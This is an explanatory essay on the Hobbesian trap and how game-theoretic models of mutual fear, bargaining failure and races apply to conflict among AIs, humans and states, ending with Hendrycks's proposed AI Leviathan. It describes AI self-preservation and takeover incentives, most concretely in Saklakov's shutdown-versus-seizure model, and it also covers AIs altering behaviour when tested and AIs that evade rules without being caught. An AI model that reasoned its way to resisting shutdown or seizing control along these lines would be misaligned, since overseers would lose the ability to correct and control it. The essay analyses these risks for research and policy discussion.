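# The Hobbesian trap and the Leviathan as a remedy for conflict involving AI

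## Hobbes's argument and the game of mutual fear

A Hobbesian trap is a situation in which each side attacks because it fears that the other will attack first, although both would prefer peace. It is named after the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people with no common power over them live in a state of war. He thought they could leave it only by setting up a sovereign, a person or assembly strong enough to punish anyone who attacks or breaks an agreement. In the twentieth century, strategists and economists restated the argument as a mathematical game, a table of what each side gains or loses from each combination of choices. Writers on artificial intelligence now apply it to conflict among AI systems, between AI systems and people, and between states racing to build advanced AI. One of them, Dan Hendrycks, has proposed an "AI Leviathan" of cooperating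 AIs as the remedy. Whether a conflict needs a sovereign to end it depends on which game the parties are playing, and Hobbes's text can be read as describing more than one.

### From the state of nature to the sovereign

Hobbes begins chapter 13, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, by arguing that people are roughly equal. Some are stronger or quicker than others, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others in the same danger. Equal ability gives everyone an equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want a thing they cannot share become enemies. Anyone who plants a field or builds a good house can expect others to band together to take it and perhaps kill the owner. The invaders then face the same danger from others.

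Hobbes finds three causes of quarrel in human nature. Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence (by which he means distrust) for safety, and glory for reputation, over trifles such as a smile or a difference of opinion. Since nobody can be sure of a neighbour, he thinks the most reasonable protection is "anticipation", which means mastering other people by force or trickery until no remaining power is great enough to be dangerous. This includes preemptive attack, when a strike is believed to be imminent, and preventive attack, when a rival is merely growing stronger. Hobbes adds that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it beyond what their security requires, so those who would gladly live "within modest bounds" have to expand too, because they could not survive for long on defence alone.

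Hobbes counted this state of nature as war even when nobody was fighting, just as a rainy season includes the dry spells between showers. Farming, trade and learning fail in it because nobody can be sure of keeping what they make. He doubted that the whole world had ever lived like this, but he believed that people in many parts of America still did, with no government beyond the family. He also pointed to civil wars and noted that people lock their doors even where armed officers enforce the laws.

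Hobbes also gives the example of kings, which complicates the argument. Kings have no one above them, so they stand towards each other "in the state and posture of gladiators", with guns on their frontiers and spies in their neighbours' countries. Yet Hobbes does not call for a sovereign over kings. He says their subjects can work behind those frontiers, so the misery of the individual state of nature does not follow. On his own account, then, the lack of a common power is not enough to bring ruin, because it also matters how much each party can keep safe behind its own defences.

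Hobbes thinks individuals can use reason to find a way out. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, he derives the rule that everyone should seek peace as far as there is hope of it, and otherwise use every advantage of war. It follows, he argues, that people should give up their right to all things when others are willing to do the same, since a person who disarms alone becomes prey. Promises do not solve the problem, because nothing is easier to break than one's word, and people keep agreements for fear of what will follow if they break them. As Hobbes writes in chapter 17, "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Modern theorists call this a commitment problem, in which a party cannot make a believable promise because it will later gain by breaking it.

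Hobbes considers several less drastic remedies in the same chapter and rejects them. A small group cannot protect its members, since a few recruits can give the other side the advantage and encourage it to attack. A large crowd in which everyone follows their own judgment cannot defend itself and soon quarrels. An alliance for a single war dissolves once the common enemy is gone. Hobbes concludes that everyone must confer their strength on one man or one assembly. Each subject covenants with every other to authorise this ruler's actions, on condition that the other does the same. A sovereign can also arise by conquest, when the defeated submit in return for their lives.

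The sovereign promises nothing. In chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, Hobbes reasons that a ruler could not contract with the crowd as a body, because it does not become one until the covenant is made. And if a subject later alleged that the ruler had broken a promise, there would be no judge over them both, and the dispute would again be settled by force. So the sovereign cannot be in breach, and the subjects cannot lawfully depose it, although chapter 14 leaves everyone the right to resist a person who comes to kill them. Hobbes has two replies to the complaint that this puts subjects at the mercy of their ruler's passions. The first is that the worst any government does to its people is hardly noticeable beside a civil war. The second is that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, because the rulers' own strength comes from their subjects' vigour. The second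 reply assumes that rulers depend on the people they rule, as human rulers do, and it would not hold for a sovereign that could do without its subjects.

### Schelling's burglar

Three centuries later the economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), asked whether fear alone could drive two rational players to attack. He wrote the paper for the American research institute RAND and later made it a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*. The paper opens with an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may fire first for fear that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is.

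The problem can be stated precisely as a small game in which two sides, A and B, choose at the same moment whether to wait or strike. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | −4, 2 |
| **A strikes** | 2, −4 | 1, 1 |

Each side likes mutual peace best. If both wait, neither gains by striking instead, since 3 is more than 2. If both strike, neither gains by waiting instead, since 1 is more than −4. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, meaning that no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which only distrust leads to conflict.

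Let *p* be the probability that the other side strikes. Waiting has an expected payoff of 3(1 − *p*) − 4*p*, or 3 − 7*p*. Striking has an expected payoff of 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 2 − *p*. Waiting is better only if *p* is below 1/6, so even a side that is 80% sure its rival will not strike should strike.

The cause is the first-strike advantage, which is how much better off a side is if it strikes before it is struck. Here it is the gap between 2 and −4. If shelters or backups leave the side that waits with 0 after an attack instead of −4, waiting is worth 3 − 3*p*, and the limit rises to 1/2. Each side can then be much less sure that the other will wait and still do better by waiting itself, even though neither has become friendlier.

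Schelling expected a small chance of attack to grow as each side took account of the other's fear, but this did not happen in his first model. He gave each player a fixed chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake, and both players knew both chances. If either chance was large enough to make one player strike, both struck; otherwise, both could see that they had nothing further to fear. Fears compounded only when the likelihood of an attack rose gradually with fear. Nervous people behave this way, and so can a military warning system. A country that grows more afraid of a surprise attack will act on weaker evidence, which produces more false alarms and gives its rival more to fear.

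Schelling also concluded from the model that a country can gain by reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or by paying to improve its enemy's alarm system. He compared this to two business partners who distrust each other and each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it.

### How a few aggressors can set everyone fighting

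In Schelling's first model, both players know how dangerous the other is. Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) makes this information private. Two governments decide whether to build new weapons, and each knows only its own cost of building, *c*. A government gains a small amount, µ, if it alone builds, and loses *d* if only its rival builds. Most governments would prefer that neither build. A few have a cost below µ and build regardless of what the other does.

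The worked game can show how these few affect the rest if each side also gets a private gain from striking, added to the payoffs in the table and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.05. About 5% of sides have a gain above 1 and prefer to strike even a rival who is certain to wait. The others know this, and a 5% chance of being attacked is enough to make any side with a gain above about 0.71 strike too. That raises the share who strike to about 32%, which is well above the 1/6 chance of attack at which striking becomes the better choice even for a side with no private gain. Every side therefore strikes, although about 95% would have kept the peace with a rival they could trust.

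Making the aggressors rarer does not help if the gains stay evenly spread. With a top value of 1.001, only one side in a thousand is committed to attack, but two more rounds of the same reasoning lead to the same result. Cutting the victim's loss to 0 only slows the process, from three rounds to five. Baliga and Sjöström call the general rule the multiplier condition. Let *F*(*c*) be the probability that a government's cost is *c* or less. If *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least *c* at every level of cost, universal arming is the only equilibrium, however small µ is.

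The condition is demanding and can fail in ways that matter in practice. The chain of fear depends on near-aggressors, the sides that need only a slight fright to attack. Suppose one side in twenty has a large private gain from attacking and the other nineteen have none. The chance of attack is then 5%, which is below 1/6, so the nineteen can wait. The chain also breaks if some sides would rather absorb an attack than fight. If a side that waits while the other attacks gets 1.5, compared with 1 from mutual war, only about 9% strike under the original spread of gains up to 1.05. The distrust must also be mutual. If everybody knows that A has no private gain, A faces only a 5% chance of attack from B and can wait, so everyone on B's side except the committed aggressors can wait too.

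In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) explicitly link the model to *Leviathan*. They identify the committed aggressors with the people Hobbes describes as taking pleasure in conquest, and the frightened majority with those who would be glad to live within modest bounds.

### Punishment and reassurance

Raising the payoff for striking alone from 2 to 5 turns the worked game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by striking no matter what the other does. Striking now beats waiting by 5 to 3 against a peaceful rival and by 1 to −4 against a hostile one. Both sides therefore strike and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by waiting. Fear plays no part in this game, because a side that was certain of its rival's good faith would still strike.

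Hobbes's sovereign changes the payoffs in both games. Suppose it always imposes a fixed penalty on anyone who strikes. Against a rival who strikes, striking yields 1 minus the penalty and waiting yields −4, so the penalty must exceed 5 to make waiting better. Against a rival who waits, the assurance game needs no penalty, and the prisoner's dilemma needs one above 2. A penalty above 5 therefore makes waiting the best choice in both games, whatever the rival does. If the sovereign punishes only half of all attacks, the penalty must exceed 10, because the expected penalty is half as large. The sovereign may be unable to impose a large enough penalty if an attacker has little to lose, or if a successful first strike would also disable the sovereign.

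Weaker enforcement can turn the prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance game, in which peace is possible but fear can still destroy it. A penalty of 3 that is sure to be imposed lowers the payoff for striking alone back to 2 and the payoff for mutual war to −2.

Reassurance is the other possible remedy, and its effect differs between the two games. In the assurance game, anything that brings each side's estimate of the danger below 1/6 makes peace the best choice. Baliga and Sjöström showed that talk alone can do this, even though every side wants its rival to wait and an attacker would therefore promise peace as readily as anyone. In their solution, the peaceful majority and the most aggressive players both send a friendly message. Players in between, who want above all to match whatever the other does, send a hostile one. If both messages are hostile, both sides hold back, because neither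 is a committed aggressor. If one is hostile and the other friendly, both sides arm. If both are friendly, the peaceful players hold back. They can take the risk because the senders of friendly messages no longer include the in-between players, who had spread the panic from the few aggressors to the many.

Baliga and Sjöström's solution depends on µ, the gain from arming alone, being small, which in their model also makes committed aggressors very rare. In the worked game, the equivalent of µ is 1, because a strike yields 1 more against a rival who waits than against one who strikes. With µ that large, their equations have no solution, even if only one side in a thousand is a committed aggressor. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, talk achieves nothing at any level of trust, because each side strikes regardless of what it believes.

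Baliga and Sjöström caution that their results on communication may not carry over from building weapons to starting wars. Where the first-strike advantage looks large, they write, the real game is more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma, to which those results do not apply. In July 1914, for example, Germany's war plan required it to defeat France within six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilise. Baliga and Sjöström recount that Russia's mobilisation set off the German attack on France, even though Russia had given assurances that the mobilisation was not aimed at Germany.

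### Which game Hobbes described

*Unravelling into war* (Alexander Schaefer and Jin-yeong Sohn, 2021) reviews and criticises several answers that Hobbes scholars have defended. The philosopher David Gauthier, like John Rawls, read the state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma and compared it to the problem of international disarmament. Hobbes's text fits this reading poorly, because his modest people do not want to attack a peaceful neighbour, and his stress on distrust would be pointless if attacking were best regardless of what one believed.

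Gregory Kavka preferred a repeated prisoner's dilemma between the same people, so that reputation counts. If everyone knows which round is the last, repetition changes nothing, because each player attacks in the last round, therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the first. If there is no known end, the threat of retaliation can keep the peace without a sovereign. In the worked version, threatening permanent war in response to one attack is enough when the chance of another round is at least 1/2, provided the victim survives to retaliate. But permanent war is also an equilibrium of that game. Jean Hampton, who took the game to be endless, explained the fighting by supposing that some players are too short-sighted to see which game they are playing. Schaefer and Sohn object that Hobbes nowhere blames fools for the fighting, since he thinks striking first is reasonable.

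Michael Moehler argues that Hobbes's state of nature is an assurance game, in which people are willing to lay down their arms and lack only the assurance that others will do the same. In his view, making people keep their agreements becomes a problem after society exists. Hobbes's rule in chapter 14, to give up one's rights when others do so too, fits this reading well, but chapter 17 fits it less well because Hobbes there gives the weakness of unenforced covenants as a reason for founding a commonwealth in the first place. Schaefer and Sohn add that the pure assurance game leaves out people who love conquest, and that it does not imply war, because mutual peace is also an equilibrium.

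That leaves mixed populations, in which most people are modest, a few are aggressive, and nobody can tell which is which. Hun Chung, Peter Vanderschraaf, and Schaefer and Sohn have all modeled such populations. In Schaefer and Sohn's model, players care about how much they have compared with others. They disagree with Vanderschraaf about how much the aggressors matter. His model needs at least a few of them to produce a war. Schaefer and Sohn reply that in chapter 13 Hobbes derives anticipation from competition and distrust before he mentions anyone who enjoys conquest. They are right about the order of the text. But they also require a faithful model to make war the only possible outcome, because Hobbes claimed to have proved that it was. That requirement is a sound test of an interpretation of Hobbes, but it is not evidence that real parties without a sovereign must fight.

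How strong a sovereign needs to be depends on the game. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, only punishment can keep the peace. In a repeated one, the parties' own retaliation may replace a sovereign's punishment. In a pure assurance game, a sovereign is one of several possible remedies, along with inspection, better defences and honest signals. The mixed case falls between these. If private gains can be as high as 1.05, a penalty of 0.5 that is sure to be imposed is enough to stop any side from wanting to strike a rival who is sure to wait, and peace holds as long as each side puts the chance of attack below 7.5%. For waiting to be every side's best choice whatever it believes about the others, the penalty must exceed 6.05.

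## Models of fear-driven conflict between humans, AIs and states

### Why rational parties fight

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is always a way to divide it that both would prefer to war. Political scientists who use the bargaining model of war start from this point and ask what stops the parties from agreeing. Suppose A and B dispute a pot worth 1, each has a 50% chance of winning it, and a war would destroy 20% of it. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, to each. Any settlement that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6, and B the rest, leaves both better off than war would.

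In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein applies the model to AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human or greater ability across tasks) whose goals conflict with human ones. He argues that settlements could easily fail because the two sides would disagree about who would win and could not trust each other to keep a deal.

The two sides can still reach a deal if both are slightly overconfident. If each puts its own chance of winning at 60%, each wants at least 0.48 of the pot, so a division can satisfy both. At 70%, each wants at least 0.56, and no division can. Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree widely about their chances, because scores on AI tests do not convert into odds of victory, there is no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and either side may bluff. Some people may refuse to see AI as an opponent and treat human victory as certain. An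 AI would then accept their offer only if it rated its own chances at 25% or less.

A first-strike advantage has the same effect even when neither side is mistaken. If whoever strikes first wins 70% of the time, each side expects 0.56 from striking first, and the pot is again too small to give both sides that much.

The commitment problem arises when power is shifting. Suppose humans and an AI divide a pot worth 1 in each of two rounds. War destroys a fifth of the value, and the winner of a war in the first round keeps both pots. Humans would win 90% of the time now but only 10% later. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2, or 1.44, to them. If they wait, the AI can get 0.72 in the second round by fighting, so it will leave them at most 0.28. Even with the whole first pot, they would end up with only 1.28. Both sides would prefer a binding deal that gave humans 1.5 and the AI 0.5 to war, but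 the AI would gain by breaking it once it was stronger. Humans therefore start a preventive war.

Goldstein expects such shifts because AI improves with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and may eventually improve itself. The two sides could adjust to gradual shifts through a series of small bargains, but not to jumps. Some bargains would themselves shift power, because accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI and winning the right to improve itself would strengthen it. This makes it hard for either side to concede.

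Goldstein also thinks a war would be hard to limit once it began. Human enemies often spare each other's cities and civilians because each has its own to lose. An AI may have neither, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. His remedies include better measurement of AI abilities, a cap on their growth, and a physical territory for AIs, so that there is a border to respect. His argument covers only AIs of roughly human power, because a vastly stronger AI would lose almost nothing by fighting and so would have little reason to settle.

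### Making peace pay

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib and Goldstein model humans and AIs as two players under current law, which treats AIs as property that their owners may delete or retrain. Each player can either attack, which means trying to permanently disempower the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. The table gives the AIs' payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
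|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each side attacks even if it is certain that the other is peaceful. If a one-sided attack yielded only 2,500 instead of 5,000, perhaps because it destroyed more of what the attacker hoped to seize, the table would describe an assurance game. Each side would then hold back as long as it put the chance of the other attacking below a third. Salib and Goldstein accept that others might model the situation that way, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma because it fits many conflicts and is the hardest to solve.

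Threats of punishment do not help in their model, because a misaligned AI already expects humans to delete or retrain it and has nothing further to lose. A right not to be deleted does little better. It works only if the AI gets more than 1,000 for obeying while humans keep more than 3,000 for exploiting it. Both conditions can be met if the two payoffs total 5,000, but not if they total 3,999, in which case the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Humans could also repeal the right later.

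Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. Courts could then enforce small deals, such as a trade of computing power for a cancer cure, and the prospect of many more such deals would give humans and AIs a reason to keep the peace. No court could enforce a promise by the two sides not to destroy each other, since a breach would leave nobody to sue. Owning property would also give AIs something to lose, so penalties would begin to deter them.

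In the table, trade has to raise the value of mutual peace above 5,000. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each side does best to keep the peace if the other does, but to attack if the other attacks. If peace is worth 6,000, each side holds back only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is below 50%. If peace is worth 15,000, that threshold rises to about 91%. The rights remove the incentive to attack a peaceful partner, but peace is robust against fear only when the gains from trade are very large.

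Gains from trade between humans and AIs require humans to have something to sell. A commenter on *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply cited comparative advantage. Even an AI that is better at every task gains by leaving humans the tasks where its lead is smallest, provided its time is scarce. However, anyone with spare computing power can run another copy of an AI, which makes its time less scarce. Comparative advantage also does not guarantee humans a wage they can live on.

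In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive argues that AIs would have a reason to respect human property even if humans no longer worked. If AIs seized the property of humans who lived off their investments, they would weaken the rules that protect their own. *Against Coercion* (2026) likewise argues that AIs would value a social contract as protection against one another. Both arguments apply only if there are many AIs with rival interests. Salib and Goldstein think it plausible that the first AGI will act as a single player, since copies with identical goals could coordinate, and a single player would have much less use for property law.

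Trade could also make the AI more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein consider this less likely than it seems, because trade also gives the AI more reason to stay peaceful. But if humans pay in computing power, each deal adds to the shift in power that Goldstein elsewhere identifies as a cause of preventive war.

Another objection is that giving AIs rights would outlaw the off-switch. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that human rights conflict all the time, and that legal systems resolve these conflicts by balancing the rights against each other, with due process. A switch that humans may use only for good reason should also threaten a well-behaved AI less than a switch its owner can use at will.

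### Weighing takeover against shutdown

Denis Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) examines how much the threat of shutdown matters to an AI. The AI in the model earns one unit of reward at each step while it runs, and humans shut it down for good with probability *p* at each step. It values a unit at the next step at γ units now, where γ is its discount factor. Cooperating is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)). If the AI seizes control, it loses *C* units at once but removes the risk of shutdown, so seizing control is worth γ/(1 − γ) − *C*. With γ at 0.99 and *p* at 1%, cooperating is worth about 50 units and seizing control is worth 99 − *C*. The AI therefore gains by seizing control if *C* is below about 49.

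Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If it instead succeeds with probability *s*, the attempt itself subtracts nothing from the AI's payoff, and failure is worth zero, then an attempt is worth 99*s* on average. The AI gains by trying only if *s* exceeds about 51%. If the shutdown risk rises to 5%, cooperation is worth only about 17 units, and the threshold falls to 17%.

The model reproduces the fear spiral. An AI that puts its odds of success at 30% does better to cooperate when the risk of shutdown, *p*, is 1%. If its overseers grow nervous and raise the risk to 5%, the same AI does better to attack, which gives them reason to raise the risk again. Saklakov keeps *p* fixed in his equations, but he notes that an AI expecting an attack in effect faces a higher *p*. Lowering the risk can reverse the spiral. With no risk of shutdown, cooperation is worth 100 and control at most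 99, so the AI has no motive to take over. Humans could lower the risk for a well-behaved AI by credibly promising to shut it down only on evidence of misconduct.

Saklakov also claims that almost any misaligned AI would have an incentive to take control, but his own figures support a weaker claim. With γ at 0.9 and a 10% risk of shutdown, the AI gains from a takeover only if the cost is below 3.74 units. With γ at 0.5, it does not gain even when the risk is 50% and the cost is zero. An AI can benefit from staying in operation, but not enough to justify a fight.

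Goals that penalise harming humans have the same effect as a higher cost of takeover. Cooperation is always worth at least 1 unit, so with γ at 0.99, a penalty above 98 removes the AI's motive to take over at any level of shutdown risk. The overseers' fear then no longer makes the AI more dangerous, so the spiral stops. Overseers may still shut the AI down needlessly if they cannot tell that its goals include the penalty. Saklakov warns that checking an advanced AI's incentives may take more computation than anyone can perform.

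### Racing states

David Tan, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (draft of May 2026), models two states racing to deploy AGI. Deployment costs *I* and is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the leader wins a prize *V*. Otherwise, there is a catastrophe and each state loses *D*. If the winner takes everything, the leader's expected payoff is π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* and the follower's is −(1 − π)*D*. The catastrophe term is the same for both, so it cancels when a state compares them, and leading is better whenever π*V* is more than *I*.

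If π is 0.5, *I* is 10, *D* is 100 and *V* is 60, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 50, so a state deploys first even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", which here runs from 20 to 120. If *D* rises to 1,000, states still start to race at a prize of 20, but the upper limit of the region rises to 1,020.

The cancellation requires the catastrophe to hurt both states equally and to be equally likely whichever of them deploys. The model also assumes that if one state holds back, its rival will deploy, and the result depends mostly on this assumption. Suppose instead that the rival deploys only with probability *q*, and both states get 0 if neither deploys. In the example, the expected loss is then 50*q* from waiting and 30 from deploying, so a state should wait if *q* is below 60%. Raising *D* to 1,000 raises this threshold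 to 96%, so a worse catastrophe does deter deployment when there is a real chance that the rival will hold back.

Tan's defence is that the race has already begun, so each state should expect the other to keep racing. He contrasts this with a model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the research institute RAND, which describes the choice before a race starts and in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. He makes a similar contrast with nuclear deterrence, where a side that waits survives, so the harm from a catastrophe is a reason not to strike.

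A race becomes even more likely if each state believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's. If a state thinks it is ten percentage points more likely than its rival to deploy AI safely, the benefit it expects from going first rises by 10 units when a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, and by 100 units when it would do 1,000.

Tan suggests making states deposit money that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate, or having the winner share the prize with the loser. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 45% of the prize. Both remedies need a common power or a substitute to enforce them, because someone must be able to collect the forfeit from a state, and a winner with overwhelming power could refuse to share.

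Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, question whether the race has begun. China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. They add that the belief that a race is under way could still start one.

A state that feared falling behind might attack its rival's AI programme instead of racing. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. The bargaining model supports the last point. In the earlier example, if war destroyed 90% of the pot instead of 20%, attacking now would be worth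 0.18 to the declining side, down from 1.44, so a small concession would be enough to prevent an attack.

The same paper also gives reasons for worry. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might take that risk again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A race would also increase tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Disbelief in superintelligence is the least dependable protection, because it would fade just as the threat became visible.

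### Testing Hobbes's conditions

Hobbes assumes that people are roughly equal, fear death, want the same scarce things, cannot see each other's intentions and gain by striking first. AIs and states meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Condition | AI against AI | AI against state | State against state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough equality | Until one pulls ahead | Only in a middle range | Yes, between nuclear powers |
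| Fear of death | Depends on the AI's goals | Depends on the AI's goals | Yes, as fear of domination |
| Scarcity | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least for the lead |
| Hidden intentions | Less so among copies | Yes, mainly the AI's | Yes |
| First-strike advantage | Unknown | Depends on timing | Weak if retaliation is assured |

**Rough equality.** For Hobbes, equality means that the weakest person can kill the strongest. Nuclear weapons give the United States and China that ability against each other, unless AI enables one of them to find and destroy the other's submarines and missile launchers. Between AIs and humans, equality is limited to AIs with what Salib and Goldstein call moderate power, which excludes AIs that humans can reliably control and AIs that could reliably overpower humanity. The best reply to this limitation is that an AI may pass through the middle range as it grows more powerful,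 and humans who foresee this have reason to strike while they still can.

**Fear of death.** Shutdown can matter to an AI that does not fear death, because the AI cannot pursue its goals once it stops running. In Saklakov's model, this gives a patient AI enough motive. The motive is weaker for an AI with many copies, which loses little when one of them stops and may lose more from retraining. Hobbes also thought that the fear of death inclines people to peace, so a sovereign would find it harder to deter an AI without an equivalent. States can survive defeat, but their leaders may fear domination almost as much as death.

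AIs and humans would compete for scarce computing power. Rendall and colleagues allow that AGI might produce enough growth to largely eliminate scarcity as a cause of conflict. Even then, only one state can be the strongest, and an AI with an open-ended goal could keep finding uses for more resources.

**Hidden intentions.** Rendall and colleagues report that leading AI systems can often tell when humans are testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, which makes their goals hard to discern. Human intentions are clearer, because companies openly replace software that does not do what they want. An AI might therefore attack because it knows what its owners will do, rather than out of mutual distrust. It would still have to guess whether they would keep a promise to spare it. States cannot count each other's AI capabilities as they count missiles. Copies of one AI could expect to share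 goals, but different AIs might understand each other's goals no better than humans do.

**First-strike advantage.** Humans have the greatest first-strike advantage before an AI has copied itself across the internet. Rendall and colleagues think the only chance to stop a hostile AI would come before it became superintelligent, so both sides might have reason to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate. Between nuclear states, assured retaliation removes most of the advantage, but states that mistakenly believed AI had restored it could still be quick to fire in a crisis. Among AIs, fast cyberattacks would favour the attacker, while backups on many machines would protect the victim, and none of these models shows which matters more. Saklakov conjectures that a single AI with something to gain from seizing power could draw all the others into conflict. In Baliga and Sjöström's model,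 the outcome would depend on how many of the others were already close to attacking.

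## Hendrycks's AI Leviathan and the objections to it

### Why competition might favour selfish AIs

Most of the models above have two players. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, imagines many AIs built by rival companies and armies, and expects the selfish ones to spread. He calls an AI selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own kind at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. An AI that helps other AIs but neglects humans also counts as selfish.

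The argument borrows the biologist Richard Lewontin's point that natural selection happens wherever individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AIs meet all three conditions, because companies adapt them to different jobs, build new ones from old ones, and imitate whatever succeeds. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a less careful one tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to do better and others will copy it. If its kind starts at 1% of all AIs and spreads 10% faster in each round of copying, it will be the majority after 49 rounds.

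Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that this process is closer to breeding than to evolution in the wild. People with foresight choose which AIs to copy, and they can choose docile ones, as breeders did with farm animals. Developers also borrow from competitors and replace whole designs at once, while natural selection works mostly through small inherited changes. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and describes AIs as selected for submissiveness, which makes the danger flattery rather than domination.

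In the example, the breeders win if they find and withdraw a tenth of the less scrupulous AIs in each round, since 1.1 × 0.9 is just below 1. The dispute therefore depends on whether developers can recognise such AIs and are willing to give them up. Hendrycks points out that an AI can sell well by merely appearing useful, and a company may be slow to withdraw one that makes money by bending the rules. Boudry and Friederich agree that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision would be a grave danger. They leave aside a separate argument, that AIs can be expected to seek power because power helps with almost any goal.

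### From good AIs to a bad outcome

The case for a Leviathan does not require AIs to be selfish. Hendrycks also argues that giving each AI a good goal would not guarantee a good overall result. Goals can conflict even inside one organisation. In 2010, the US Department of Agriculture urged Americans to eat more cheese while another federal agency urged them to eat less saturated fat. An AI that delegates parts of a job to other AIs could have the same problem.

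Agents can also undermine a goal they all share. No fisher wants the fish to run out, but each gains by catching more, whatever the others do. In a military example, leaders believe that giving their AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10% risk of losing control of them, but that refusing means certain defeat by an enemy that has accepted the risk. Both sides may then accept the risk. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one side loses control is 19%.

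Obedient AIs would not solve this problem, because each would obey its own side. The breeding objection, even if it is right, therefore does not refute this part of the argument. Hendrycks concludes that many AIs pursuing their own goals could create a free-for-all resembling the state of nature. However, his examples involve different games. Overfishing is a prisoner's dilemma, while the Cold War practice of keeping missiles ready for immediate launch is closer to an assurance game, in which reassurance might replace a sovereign.

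### The proposed coalition

Hendrycks's proposed remedy is an AI Leviathan, a group of AIs that cooperate, with human help, to stop any AI from exploiting the others. Members delegate their power to the group in exchange for protection and order. Hendrycks takes the name from Hobbes and the mechanism from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm. Among capuchin monkeys, the strongest male eats first and mates with any female he chooses. Boehm argued that humans often escaped this kind of rule because weaker individuals combined against anyone who tried to dominate them, an arrangement he called a reverse dominance hierarchy. Weapons helped because they let a small person kill a large one.

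This arrangement does not need unselfish members, because people who would like to rule may still prefer equality to being ruled by someone else. This matters for Hendrycks because he expects competition to eliminate the unselfish AIs that a coalition of altruists would need.

Hendrycks also cites the philosopher Peter Railton's Oxford lectures when he calls a Leviathan the best protection against an AI that is already malicious. Railton (2022) was mainly concerned with AIs of limited intelligence, such as self-driving cars. He argued that they could help address AI's risks if they learned to respond to morally relevant features of a situation when dealing with each other and with people. According to Kiener's *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022*, Railton described such systems as allies and proposed a new social contract that would include them, though the link to Hobbes is Kiener's, not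 Railton's.

Railton's contract relies more on mutual benefit than on force. In an interview with Devolder (2022), he imagined drivers who trick self-driving cars into giving way. The cars would learn to block them preemptively, and everyone would be stuck at the junction again. Honest signals would get everyone through faster. Automated fishing boats that value only their own catch would overfish, but boats that give some weight to the others' catch could learn to fish sustainably. Hendrycks's coalition is for the harder case of an AI that gives no weight to anyone else. When Devolder suggested that a single bad and powerful AI might destroy the world, Railton agreed that this was a real worry.

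Hendrycks wants developers to start early on the infrastructure that AIs with different goals would need to cooperate openly, unlike the internet's designers, who gave little thought to security and left problems that decades of patches have not fully fixed. Humans would belong to the coalition too, because a group of AIs with too much autonomy might turn against them.

Besides the coalition, Hendrycks wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation, with approval before a product enters service, and to negotiate treaties limiting its dangers. He would withhold rights from AIs for the next several decades and avoid building AIs that can suffer, since early rights would limit people's power to decide which AIs spread. Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs property and contract rights so that they have something to lose. Withholding rights also creates a difficulty for the coalition,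 which would protect its AI members from one another but not from owners who can delete them. This would give those members a shared grievance against humans.

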